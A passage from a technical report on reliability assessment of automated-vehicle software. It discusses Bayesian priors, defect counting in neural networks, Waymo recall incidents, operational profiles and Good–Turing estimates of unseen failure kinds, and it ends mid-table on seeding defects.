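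Zhao and colleagues still consider a growth model an appropriate source of priors for conservative Bayesian inference, provided the team overcomes some practical difficulties. The team has to remove unnecessary disengagements from the log, find the dangerous situations that the log missed, and convert forecasts of the time to the next failure into a distribution for the failure rate.

The model must also be well calibrated at the confidence level the prior will use. If the prior is a 99% confidence statement, it isn't enough for the model's medians to have been roughly right. Calibration at that level is hard to check. Suppose a model's 99% statements are true only 97% of the time, so that it is wrong three times as often as it should be. It still has about a one in five chance of being wrong no more than once in 100 independent forecasts.

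### When the log leaves out the type of failure

When an assessor knows only how many times a system failed, a cautious method may not make up for the missing detail. Salako and Muhammad showed this in August 2026 by comparing conservative Bayesian inference with and without knowledge of whether a monitor's failures were false alarms or missed hazards.

An invented example shows how the problem arises. A good monitor fails about once per million decisions, almost always with a false alarm, and misses a hazard once per billion. A bad monitor fails once per 100,000 decisions, and false alarms and missed hazards are equally common. An assessor is 90% sure that a particular monitor is good, and it then fails once in 100,000 decisions.

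| What the log records | Probability that the monitor is good |
|---|---|
| One false alarm | 82% |
| One failure, type unknown | 69% |
| One missed hazard | 0.4% |

The figure for an unknown type is an average of the other two, weighted by how likely each type was. If the failure was a missed hazard, 69% is far too optimistic.

In Salako and Muhammad's example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails on no more than about one decision in 9 billion. As long as there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the log records failure types. But suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log gives the type of failure, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to recover the previous level of confidence. Without the type, the same calculation gives only about a thousandth of that number.

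Even the larger figure holds only if the assessor can say that neither type of failure is rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. Otherwise, the least favourable prior allows for a good monitor that never makes the type of error just observed. That error then rules out the good monitor, and no number of correct decisions can restore confidence.

If the log doesn't show the type of each failure, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every combination of types consistent with the log and use the lowest answer. For example, two failures could be two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each, so the assessor needs three calculations. The result may be very pessimistic, but the assessor can improve it by finding out which types of failure occurred.

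If a monitor makes the vehicle brake and no crash follows, it can be hard to tell whether the braking prevented a crash or was unnecessary. Engineers can replay the situation in simulation without the braking, but the answer depends on how realistic the simulation is. Salako and Muhammad don't include this uncertainty in their calculations.

The same problem affects the disengagement data. California's original reports describe the cause of each disengagement, but Zheng and colleagues list no column for causes in the DR-AIR files. A team interested in dangerous failures should therefore go back to the original reports and record the type and severity of every failure in its own tests.

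### A check for the invented program

The most useful test for the invented team is to hold out its newest release. The team should forecast release 2's results from release 1's data and the known code changes, and write the forecasts down before looking at any results. This tests whether forecasts carry over from one release to the next, which a u-plot for release 1 alone can't show. A team with more releases can repeat the test for each one.

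The table gives three forecasts of how many defects the first 200 hours of testing will find in release 2's planner. All three start with 66 new defects. The first two also include 24 inherited defects, while the third, from Littlewood's model, includes 96.

| Forecast | Inherited | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto, all defects alike | 6.6 | 18.1 | 24.6 |
| Inherited defects much harder to find | 1.0 | 18.1 | 19.1 |
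| Littlewood's model | 8.7 | 11.0 | 19.7 |

Suppose the team finds 20 defects. If the counts are Poisson, this total favours Littlewood's model over Goel–Okumoto by a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, and doesn't distinguish Littlewood's model from the second forecast at all. If engineers then trace 9 of the 20 to release 1, the ratio over Goel–Okumoto rises to 7.5, and the second forecast is practically ruled out because it predicted only about one inherited defect. As with the monitor, recording the type of each event makes it much easier to tell the models apart.

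The team should then vary its priors. It expects 18 defects to be left after the full 1,000 hours if they follow Goel–Okumoto, and 97 if they follow Littlewood's model. The next table shows how the average depends on the prior probability of Littlewood's model, with the rest going to Goel–Okumoto.

| Initial probability of Littlewood's model | Expected defects left | Probability after the check | Expected defects left after the check |
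|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 45% | 54 |
| 30% | 42 | 76% | 78 |
| 50% | 58 | 88% | 88 |

Suppose the team had decided in advance to extend testing if it expected more than 40 defects to remain. The decision depended on the choice of prior before the check, but now the expected number is above 40 with all three priors, so the team would extend testing whichever one it used.

The team should also vary the doubtful data. If three of the nine inherited defects were actually new, the ratio would fall from 7.5 to 0.7, slightly favouring Goel–Okumoto. With an initial probability of 30%, the expected number of remaining defects would then be about 37, just below the threshold. Before deciding, the team should ask an engineer who knows the planner to confirm where each of the 20 defects came from.

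## Finding where a defect count fails for neural networks

The check on release 2's planner relied on tracing defects to particular lines of code. The vehicle's perception network has no such lines, so a team must decide what counts as a defect before it can count them.

The planner's defect counts rest on five assumptions: defects are separate, their number is fixed when testing starts, a repair removes one defect without affecting the others, each defect has a stable failure rate, and engineers can recognise the same defect in the next release. All five are only roughly true of ordinary code, and much less true of a neural network.

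### Separating one defect from another

Engineers usually define a defect in ordinary code by its repair, but the same failure can be repaired in more than one way. Suppose the planner brakes too late behind buses. One engineer might correct the code that estimates a bus's speed, while another might increase the following distance. If the bad estimate also causes late lane changes, the first engineer has repaired both problems and logs one defect. The second has repaired only the braking, and somebody will later log the lane changes as another defect. A defect count therefore depends partly on convention, but the team can adopt a rule, such as one defect per approved code change, and engineers who follow it will get similar totals.

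The rule is harder to apply when the failure involves perception. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but then an obstruction temporarily hid the officer. Either better tracking of hidden people or a planning rule to wait until the officer reappeared might have prevented the collision.

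Each output of a neural network depends on many weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and changing one weight affects many outputs. An engineer can't normally find the weights that made the network miss one pedestrian and correct only those. Researchers have therefore tried to define a network's defects by grouping its errors.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, call the notion of a fault "elusive" in neural networks. They group images that have similar features and that the network got wrong in similar ways, and assume that each group is one fault. They do this because many wrong predictions have the same cause, so counting each one separately would exaggerate how much a set of tests found.

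Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, group errors by what happened inside the network. For each error, they make a heatmap of how much each neuron contributed to the output, then cluster the heatmaps. They report that this identified all the distinct causes of error in the automotive networks they studied. Confirming such a result requires knowing the causes independently, which is easier with simulated images than with road recordings.

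Both methods are sensible ways to organise errors, but they can group the same errors differently, because two images that look alike to a person can produce different heatmaps. Both also require a setting for how similar two errors must be to count as one kind, and that setting can affect the defect count more than the test results do.

In the invented program, the perception network failed on 200 of 10,000 recorded scenes. An engineer might put every pedestrian missed in low light into one group, or might separate those in dark clothes from those beside parked vans. The table applies Chao's formula, which estimates a total from the kinds seen once and twice, to the same 200 failures under four groupings:

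| Grouping | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures are one kind | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coarse | 40 | 12 | 6 | 52 |
| Fine | 90 | 50 | 20 | about 153 |
| Every failure is its own kind | 200 | 200 | 0 | no finite estimate |

The coarse grouping gives 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52, so 12 kinds remain unseen. The fine one gives 90 + 50²/(2 × 20) = 152.5, so about 62 remain unseen. By the usual formula, the standard error of Chao's estimate is about 9 for the coarse total and 24 for the fine one, so chance doesn't explain a difference of 100. Collecting more failures would make each estimate more precise, but the team still wouldn't know which grouping to use.

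Retraining can partly test a grouping. If the team trains the network on half the images in a group and it then handles the other half, the images probably have something in common. But retraining on low-light pedestrians may help with all of them, and more with those beside vans, which would support both the broader grouping and the narrower one.

Real incident counts have the same problem. Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, 13 Waymo vehicles drove into freeway construction zones. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, files all 13 as one record. Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), would support several other counts. Six of the vehicles drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and seven drove between cones in the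 San Francisco Bay Area. All 13 events happened on three dates. Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The filing doesn't contain enough detail to tell whether there was one defect, two or more.

### Fixing the number at the start of testing

Growth models such as Jelinski–Moranda start with N defects and subtract one for each repair. This is a simplification even for ordinary code, since repairs can add defects and developers often keep adding features during testing. The number of defects can also change without an edit to the code. If the invented vehicle moves to a city with trams, code that ignores trams becomes defective.

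An unchanged trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so once someone has settled the correct answers, the set of inputs it gets wrong is fixed. But that set is far too large to give a useful count, because slightly brightening an image the network gets wrong usually produces another one. Only grouping these inputs gives a manageable number, and the number of groups depends on which situations the team has thought to include.

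Aghababaeyan and colleagues provide some evidence that the variety of the tests matters. They compared test sets for five networks on four image data sets. Measures of how many neurons a test set activates, which are meant to resemble code coverage, had no correlation with the number of faults found. A measure called geometric diversity did. To calculate it, they used a separate image-recognition network to turn each image into a row of numbers describing its content. If V is the table of these rows, the diversity is

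G = det(V × Vᵀ),

which is the squared volume that the rows span. For two images whose rows have length one, G is 0 if the rows are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, G is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36.

A team that wants to find more kinds of failure should therefore vary its scenes, and shouldn't treat a high share of activated neurons as a sign that few are left to find. But the "faults" in this comparison are groups of errors, so the result depends partly on how the errors were grouped.

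The number of failures also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. The perception network scores each possible pedestrian and reports those above the threshold. Suppose that a threshold of 0.5 produces 200 failures, of which 80 are missed pedestrians and 120 are false alarms. Lowering it to 0.3 might produce 280 failures, with 50 missed pedestrians and 230 false alarms. The count rises although the network's weights are the same, and the vehicle may well be safer.

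### Repairing one defect without disturbing the rest

For the planner, the team assumed that one in twenty repairs introduced a new defect. Engineers can limit this damage by checking which parts of the program use the changed lines and rerunning the tests for those parts. Retraining a neural network, however, usually adjusts all its weights, so a repair meant to improve its detection of cyclists can also affect its detection of pedestrians, traffic cones and everything else.

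Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied cases that an old image classifier got right and its replacement got wrong, which they call negative flips. An overall error rate can hide them, because

new errors = old errors − errors corrected + negative flips.

Suppose the invented team retrains its perception network, and failures on the same 10,000 scenes fall from 200 to 150. The retrained network might have corrected 50 scenes and broken none, or corrected 110 and broken 60. Both leave 150 failures, but in the second case 40% of them are new. A fleet using that network in a million similar scenes would fail in about 6,000 that the old network handled.

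This weakens the argument from release 1's safe driving. The new network has a lower overall failure rate, but it is more dangerous if the scenes it corrected were mostly false alarms and the scenes it broke include children it fails to detect. The team needs to compare the two networks scene by scene and record the severity of each change.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new network to match the old one's outputs, with extra emphasis on images that the old one had classified correctly. Using a group of networks as the old model reduced negative flips further. These methods are worth trying, but they don't guarantee that no negative flips remain. Freezing most of the weights doesn't guarantee it either, because the unfrozen weights still affect many outputs.

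A test can detect negative flips only in the situations it covers. If the team found none among the 9,800 scenes that the old network handled, the 95% upper limit on their frequency would still be about 1 in 3,300 such scenes, assuming the scenes were independent and typical of real driving. Scenes from a few streets would be much weaker evidence.

### Waymo's repairs and the incidents after them

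In Waymo's school-bus recall, a change to one part of the software caused trouble in another. An existing feature moved Waymo's vehicles out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes judged that a Waymo vehicle waiting for a school bus was in the way, and drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour, but had received 12 traffic citations for it between 25 September and 14 November.

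The accounting for release 2 of the invented planner would have handled this badly, because it would have counted the older feature as unchanged code with the same failure rate as before. But a change elsewhere made that feature cause failures it had apparently never caused. It also isn't clear which release the defect belongs to. The fix stopped the software from prioritizing moving out of the way over waiting for the bus, so an engineer who defines defects by their repairs would trace it to the older feature, while one who goes by when the failures began would trace it to August.

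Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. The company believed that its vehicles now performed better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). But incidents continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

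The count after the fix covers a much longer period than the count before it. Eight weeks passed between the first known event, on 22 September, and the end of the update, and another 50 passed before NHTSA opened its query. Even if the fix had cut the weekly number of incidents by 80%, there would have been ten afterwards for every eight before. School holidays would lower the later figure, and more driving would raise it. In October 2025, NHTSA reported that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and had driven more than 100 million miles in total by that July. If the 270 million miles that Fortune reported through June 2026 are on the same basis, the average over the intervening year was nearer 3.5 million a week.

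A rate of incidents per mile, or preferably per stopped school bus, would help show whether the fix worked. Outsiders can't calculate one because NHTSA has marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Bot Mutiny also stresses that a query isn't a finding that the fix failed, and quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

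The early reports also need careful reading. A letter from the Austin school district, published by NHTSA, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the software updates. Waymo didn't finish the update until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved vehicles that still had the old software. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) places all 19 after the update, which contradicts the district's letter. It also reports that a remote operator in Michigan misidentified a school bus in one case. If so, human error contributed to at least one incident, and removing every software defect might not have prevented it.

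Some incidents clearly happened after the fix. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining events in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, but hasn't yet determined the cause. The fix may have been incomplete, or the vehicles may have passed the buses for a different reason. Anyone fitting a growth model would need to know which, because the first would be a failed repair and the second another defect.

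The freeway recalls involve a longer series of repairs. After the April events in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its vehicles recognised and responded to closures. Seven more vehicles entered closed lanes on 18 May, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. When Waymo first filed in June, it hadn't yet installed a remedy. The amended filing describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the vehicle if it may be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the software by 29 June.

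In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo had issued an update on 6 November to reduce its vehicles' exposure to closed lanes.

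| Change | Date | Incidents reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus update | finished 17 November 2025 | most of those that NHTSA identified |
| Measures for freeway closures | between 20 April and 18 May 2026 | 7 on 18 May |
| Construction-zone update | finished 29 June 2026 | 8 from 1 October to 6 November |
| Update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | 6 November 2026 | 3 on 9 November |

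The last row shows that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but gives little evidence of whether it made the problem rarer. At the earlier rate of eight incidents in 37 days, the chance of at least one in the next three days was about even. Three incidents on one day would be surprising if they were independent, but Rivers describes the three cars as driving into one construction zone, so one unusual closure may have caused all three. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. In late November it was still working on a remedy, and its freeway service was halted.

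The safety researcher Philip Koopman had already criticised this pattern after the June recall. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he lists three problems (flooded roads, school buses and construction zones) where Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and further incidents followed. He asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning has made fixes harder, but offers no evidence that it has.

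The filings don't contain enough information to answer that question. Companies often use learned components to predict other road users' intentions and recognise construction zones, but Waymo doesn't say whether a learned component caused either problem, and it left the cause field blank in both the school-bus and June filings. The recalls are good evidence that repairs to a modern automated vehicle can be incomplete, but not that neural networks are harder to repair than hand-written code, because a conflict between priorities could occur in either.

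### Giving each defect a stable failure rate

In hand-written code, a defect's failure rate is stable only while the operational profile is stable. Hand-written code still has an advantage over neural networks, because engineers who understand a defect can often state exactly what triggers it, such as two cyclists in a roundabout. The planner fails every time that situation occurs, so the defect's failure rate is how often it occurs.

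Even in ordinary code, running a faulty line doesn't always cause a failure. For example, a line that divides by a distance fails only when the distance is zero. Aghababaeyan and colleagues explain that testers still often assume that inputs which run the same code will either all fail or all succeed. They point out that adversarial inputs, which are usually ordinary inputs with small, deliberate changes, break this assumption for neural networks.

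For the perception network, describing a situation seldom determines whether it will fail. Suppose the vehicle passes a pedestrian beside a parked van twice an hour. The network misses 1% of these pedestrians in daylight and 5% at dusk. If a tenth of the encounters happen at dusk, it misses

2 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.028 pedestrians per hour.

In winter, with 40% of the encounters at dusk, the figure is 0.052. The team could count a defect for vans, one for dusk, or one for the combination, and each choice gives a different rate. The 1% and 5% are themselves averages over clothing, distance and weather.

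Retraining can change these percentages even when it was done for another purpose. If the team retrains the network to detect more cyclists and the share of pedestrians it misses at dusk rises from 5% to 8%, the summer failure rate rises from 0.028 to 0.034 per hour. This is an increase of about a fifth, although nobody has changed a "pedestrian defect". In the growth models for the planner, defects can have different failure rates, but each defect's rate stays constant until it is repaired.

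This also undermines Bishop and Bloomfield's limit of N/(et), which assumes that each defect's failure rate stays the same until the defect is repaired. If N is set to 52 or 153 kinds of perception failure, the result is not guaranteed to be an upper limit after retraining.

### Recognising a defect in the next release

The accounting for release 2 separates inherited defects from new ones. Shi and colleagues found that this can be difficult even in code, but an engineer who knows the program can use a version-control system to tell them apart in many cases.

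The same system can store every version of a neural network, but comparing two versions mostly shows that millions of numbers have changed. The practical alternative is to run both networks on the same scenes, which identifies failures that both share but does not establish that those failures have the same cause.

Suppose release 1 failed on 12 scenes with cyclists partly hidden by parked cars. Release 2 fails on five of the 12 and on six similar scenes that release 1 handled. The team could say that release 2 inherited one defect, which retraining partly repaired. It could also say that retraining removed the old defect and introduced a new one, leaving five failures unexplained. Both descriptions fit the results, but the team would count one inherited defect under the first and one new defect under the second.

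Clustering failures doesn't show whether the old and retrained networks fail for the same reason. Fahmy and colleagues' heatmaps describe the neurons of one trained network, and a neuron in the retrained network may respond to different things. Grouping by image features avoids this problem because the features can come from a separate network that stays the same. But those groups only identify similar scenes, not why each network failed on them.

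An outside assessor faces the same question with Waymo's freeway recalls. The June filing concerned construction zones, and the November recall concerned closed lanes, which often occur in construction zones. The assessor could treat November's incidents as the June defect surviving an unsuccessful repair, or as a new defect. Treating them as the June defect lowers the estimate of how often repairs succeed, while treating them as a new defect raises the number of defects in the new software. Either choice would affect the prior for the next release, and the effects can be quite different.

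### Models that relax the assumptions

Some of the models already used for the planner don't need all five assumptions. Musa–Okumoto has no finite total, so it can be used without deciding whether there are 52 kinds of failure or 153. Littlewood–Verrall doesn't model individual defects, and it allows for repairs that make the program worse. These are advantages for a system that engineers repair frequently.

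Both models still need a series of repairs to estimate a trend. The planner's 120 defects led to 120 repairs, but the perception team collected 200 failures and then retrained once. The network's failure rate in constant conditions didn't change until it was retrained, so the times of those 200 failures show no reliability growth to extrapolate. Retraining lowered the rate from 2% to 1.5% of scenes, but two points are too few to predict the effect of the next retraining. Twenty retrainings would give the team a more useful series, provided it hadn't also changed the network's design, the training data or the test scenes.

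Models of imperfect repair relax the assumption that every repair succeeds. In the version of Jelinski–Moranda that Soyer describes, each repair succeeds with probability q. Retraining corrected 110 of the 200 failed scenes, so the team might set q to 0.55. If the corrections were independent, the standard error of this estimate would be about 3.5 percentage points. But all 200 outcomes came from one retraining, so for predicting the next one, the team has closer to one observation than 200. Another run with a different random starting point might correct 60 scenes or 150.

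The model also needs a way to add the 60 scenes that retraining broke. A builder could include a rate for new defects, as some imperfect-repair models do. This would describe the totals correctly, but the items counted would be failed scenes from one test set, so doubling the number of scenes would roughly double the total without making the network any worse.

### Counting defects in the training code and labels

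A team can count some defects in neural networks, those in the training code and in the data labels. For example, a script might mirror images without swapping the labels for left and right. An engineer can repair this single defect by changing particular lines, and the version-control system will show whether the next release still has it. The methods for the planner suit training code about as well as they suit the planner.

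Wrong labels are also separate and countable. Suppose two people independently check the same 1,000 pedestrian labels. One finds 24 mistakes and the other finds 20, with 16 in common, so together they have found 28. Capture–recapture estimates the total as 24 × 20 / 16, or 30. If these labels are typical of a training set of 100,000, about 3,000 labels in the set are wrong, or more if some mistakes are hard for both people to see.

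Predicting the trained network's behaviour from these counts is difficult. Three thousand random labelling mistakes may do little harm because the correct labels outnumber them, while 50 that all label people in wheelchairs as luggage trolleys could teach the network to make the same mistake on the road. Correcting a label has no effect until the team retrains the network. Retraining will also change other behaviour, so the team can't attribute every improvement to the corrected labels or every new failure to a mistake in them.

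A neural network can still fail when its code and labels contain no mistakes. If the training data contain no images of people on horseback, for example, the network may fail to detect a rider. Developers could count the missing images as a defect in the data, but they would then have to list every situation the data should include, and the number of defects would depend on how finely they divided those situations.

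The Bayesian network can still include the number of defects in the training code and the share of wrong labels, with arrows from both to the perception network's failure rate. The team could estimate the effect of wrong labels by adapting defect seeding. It would add a known number of wrong labels to a copy of the data, retrain several times, and compare the failure rates with those of networks trained on the original labels. It should run the experiment with both random and systematic labeling errors, since the same number of each can have very different effects.

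## Estimating failure rates for learned components and joining them to the defect count

The number of defects in a neural network depends on how the team groups its failures, but the team can measure how often the network fails. The team needs a separate failure rate for each driving condition, because a network that is reliable on clear roads may fail often in construction zones.

### Failure rates by driving condition

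If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of the demands on the network, and the network fails on a fraction λᵢ of those demands, the overall failure rate is

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₙλₙ.

The shares are the operational profile. In the invented program, suppose a demand is an encounter with another road user and a failure is losing track of someone in the vehicle's path. Such failures are much rarer than the errors in the 200 failed scenes, many of which were harmless.

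| Condition | Share of demands | Failures per 100,000 demands | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear roads | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rain | 9% | 10 | 0.9 |
| Construction zones | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |

The overall rate is 2.8 failures per 100,000 demands. If construction zones rise from 1% to 3% of demands and clear roads fall to 88%, the same software fails about 4.8 times per 100,000, an increase that a team could not have predicted from the overall rate alone.

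The conditions are also a grouping, but a less troublesome one than a list of defects. Splitting construction zones into day and night leaves the overall rate at 2.8, as long as the operational profile stays the same. A finer division helps only when the team wants to predict what happens when the profile changes.

Rare conditions need more testing than their share of use would give them. If the team divides a million test demands in proportion to use, construction zones get 10,000 and produce about ten failures, so the standard error of their failure rate is about 32 per 100,000. Testing each condition in proportion to wᵢ√λᵢ gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. Construction zones then get about 78,000 demands, and the standard error falls to 11 per 100,000.

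### When the operational profile is uncertain too

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, models uncertainty in both the rates and the shares. Each condition's accident rate has a beta distribution, and the shares have a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several shares that add up to 100%. Every mile driven in a condition updates the estimate of its accident rate and raises the estimate of its share.

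In one of Popov's invented examples, five vehicles drive 500 miles through five conditions without an accident, yet the expected rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. The accident-free miles lower the expected rate in the worst condition from 6.6 to 4.7, but the expected share of driving in that condition rises from 10% to 23%. If the shares had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95.

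Whether the worse forecast is right depends on why the vehicles drove where they did. If the team deliberately sent them into difficult conditions, those miles are no evidence of where customers will drive. It is safest to update the shares only with miles from ordinary service, and the rates with all miles. Popov similarly suggests that an individual vehicle could use its own miles for the profile and the whole fleet's miles for the rates.

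Popov also compares the model with conservative Bayesian inference. Before the 500 miles, the probability that the accident rate is below 3 per 1,000 miles is 82%. Afterwards, conservative Bayesian inference raises it to 93%, while Popov's model lowers it to 76%. Popov therefore doubts that the conservative method is always conservative. However, that method assumes a constant mix of conditions, so the example is better read as a warning to check that assumption.

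Popov's model makes the questionable assumption that failure rates in different conditions are independent. Ten thousand safe miles in drizzle then provide no evidence about heavy rain. A model with a single rate instead treats every mile as equally informative about every condition. For a neural network, miles in one condition probably provide some evidence about other conditions, but less than about their own. A hierarchical model like the one for successive releases could represent this. Popov found no public data for testing the method on real vehicles.

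### Dividing the inputs into tiny cells

Even within one condition, a network handles some inputs better than others. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the possible inputs into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. It estimates each cell's failure rate and the share of inputs in use that fall in that cell, then calculates the same weighted sum.

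They make the cells smaller than the smallest distance between two examples with different correct answers. They estimate the shares by placing a smooth bump on each recorded input and adding up the bumps. For the failure rates, they sample random inputs from each cell and check the network's answers. If a cell contains no recorded input, they take the network's most common answer there as correct. If it contains examples with conflicting answers, they assume that the network always fails there.

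| Data | Error on test data | Average over cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, set 1 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, set 2 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points in a square, set 3 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The image networks do worse by this method than on ordinary test data because small changes to an image often make them fail.

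The results for the points are harder to accept. If the recorded data represent actual use, as the method assumes, the error on test data should estimate the same quantity as the last column. For set 2, the test error is almost ten times higher. Treating the network's own answers as correct in empty cells or smoothing the shares too much could hide errors.

The reported upper limits also look too low. For set 1, the 97.5% limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Zhao and colleagues' formula, with their reported variance of 0.000004, would put the limit at about 0.88%.

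Scaling the method up to a vehicle's cameras would be difficult. Evaluating each cell for the small photographs took 6.74 seconds, so the 23,000 most-used cells would take about 43 hours on one machine. Zhao and colleagues suggest evaluating enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. But that assumption alone adds 1,000 failures per 100,000 demands to the estimate, far more than the 2.8 the invented team is trying to measure.

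In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues instead evaluated a random sample of regions around recorded images and weighted the results by how often each region occurs in use. They also compared ordinary networks with ones trained to resist small, deliberate changes to images. For the photographs, this training reduced the estimated failure rate but raised the error on test data from 8.5% to 16.3%. A team choosing between the two kinds of network would need to know whether the small changes resemble real camera noise. For now, broad conditions such as rain are more practical for a whole perception system, while the cell method might suit a narrow task like reading traffic lights.

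### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

A list of driving conditions may also leave out something important. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, distinguish this problem, where the model lacks a relevant kind of event, from randomness and poorly known rates. They consider it important for a release decision to estimate how much of this uncertainty remains. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that ISO 21448 similarly calls for evaluating whether the vehicle is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour.

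The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, addresses this without requiring the total number of kinds. If kind i causes a fraction pᵢ of failures, the chance that the failure after the first n is of a new kind averages

Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same. So

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / failures observed.

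The table applies this to the 200 failed scenes from the invented perception network.

| Grouping | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next failure is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are one kind | 0 | 0% |
| Coarse | 12 | 6% |
| Fine | 50 | 25% |
| Every failure is its own kind | 200 | 100% |

The estimate depends on the grouping, as the estimated number of kinds did. Chance matters less, since the standard errors for the coarse and fine groupings are about 2 and 4 percentage points. But the team can choose a grouping that suits its decision, such as grouping two failures if the same driving restriction would prevent both. It can then check the estimate against the next 100 failures, but it could never directly check a total of 52 or 153 kinds.

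*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a strict but much weaker guarantee, which holds for any distribution of kinds if the observations are independent. With 200 failures, it gives 95% confidence only that the estimate is within 36 percentage points of the truth. With 10,000 failures, the margin falls to about 5 points.

In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied the method to fuzzing, in which a tool automatically feeds a program many generated inputs, to estimate the chance that the next input reveals something new about the program's behaviour. Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using that chance to estimate the risk that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, if the attacker has a similar tool and no more resources than the assessor. The equivalent condition for a vehicle is that future driving resembles the driving that produced the recorded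 failures, so failures from a test track full of staged hazards don't qualify.

Vehicle failures also tend to come in runs, and *Just Wing It* (2024) notes that the known guarantees for such dependent sequences hold only under restrictive conditions. For example, if the team counted each failed scene as two failures because the error lasted for two camera frames, no kind of failure would appear exactly once, and the estimated chance of a new kind would be zero. The team should count separate encounters, preferably at different places, instead of frames.

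More testing may reduce the chance of a new kind of failure only slowly. If the most common kind is four times as frequent as the second, nine times as frequent as the third, and so on, that chance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of failures seen. A chance of 6% after 200 failures would then fall to 0.6% only after about 20,000. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are many rare triggers, finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may cost too much.

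The team can also apply the method to driving conditions without waiting for failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it from conditions with no data to conditions with too little. Suppose the team sorts 10,000 scenes by weather, light and road type, and finds 40 combinations once, 25 twice and 20 three times. By the general Good–Turing formula, the chance that the next scene belongs to a combination seen fewer than three times is (40 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 20) / 10,000, or 1.5%, so the team has almost no evidence about that share of driving.

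These estimates don't identify the missing conditions. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) looks for them with a Bayesian network and about 20,000 records from a car with lidar. Experts first draw a network of conditions, such as occlusion, that make the perception system miss objects. The method then picks out scenes with more surprising results than the network predicts, and the experts look for a cause. If they suspect dense traffic, they add a node for it and check whether fewer scenes remain surprising. Dense traffic can also hide objects, so its node may need arrows to both occlusion and missed objects.

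### Planting defects in a neural network

Teams can also adapt defect seeding to neural networks. *DeepMutation* (2018) proposed planting defects in the training data, the training program or the trained weights. When testing a vehicle, a team can also alter the network's inputs or outputs.

| What the team changes | Example | Retraining needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Label some pedestrians as luggage trolleys | Yes |
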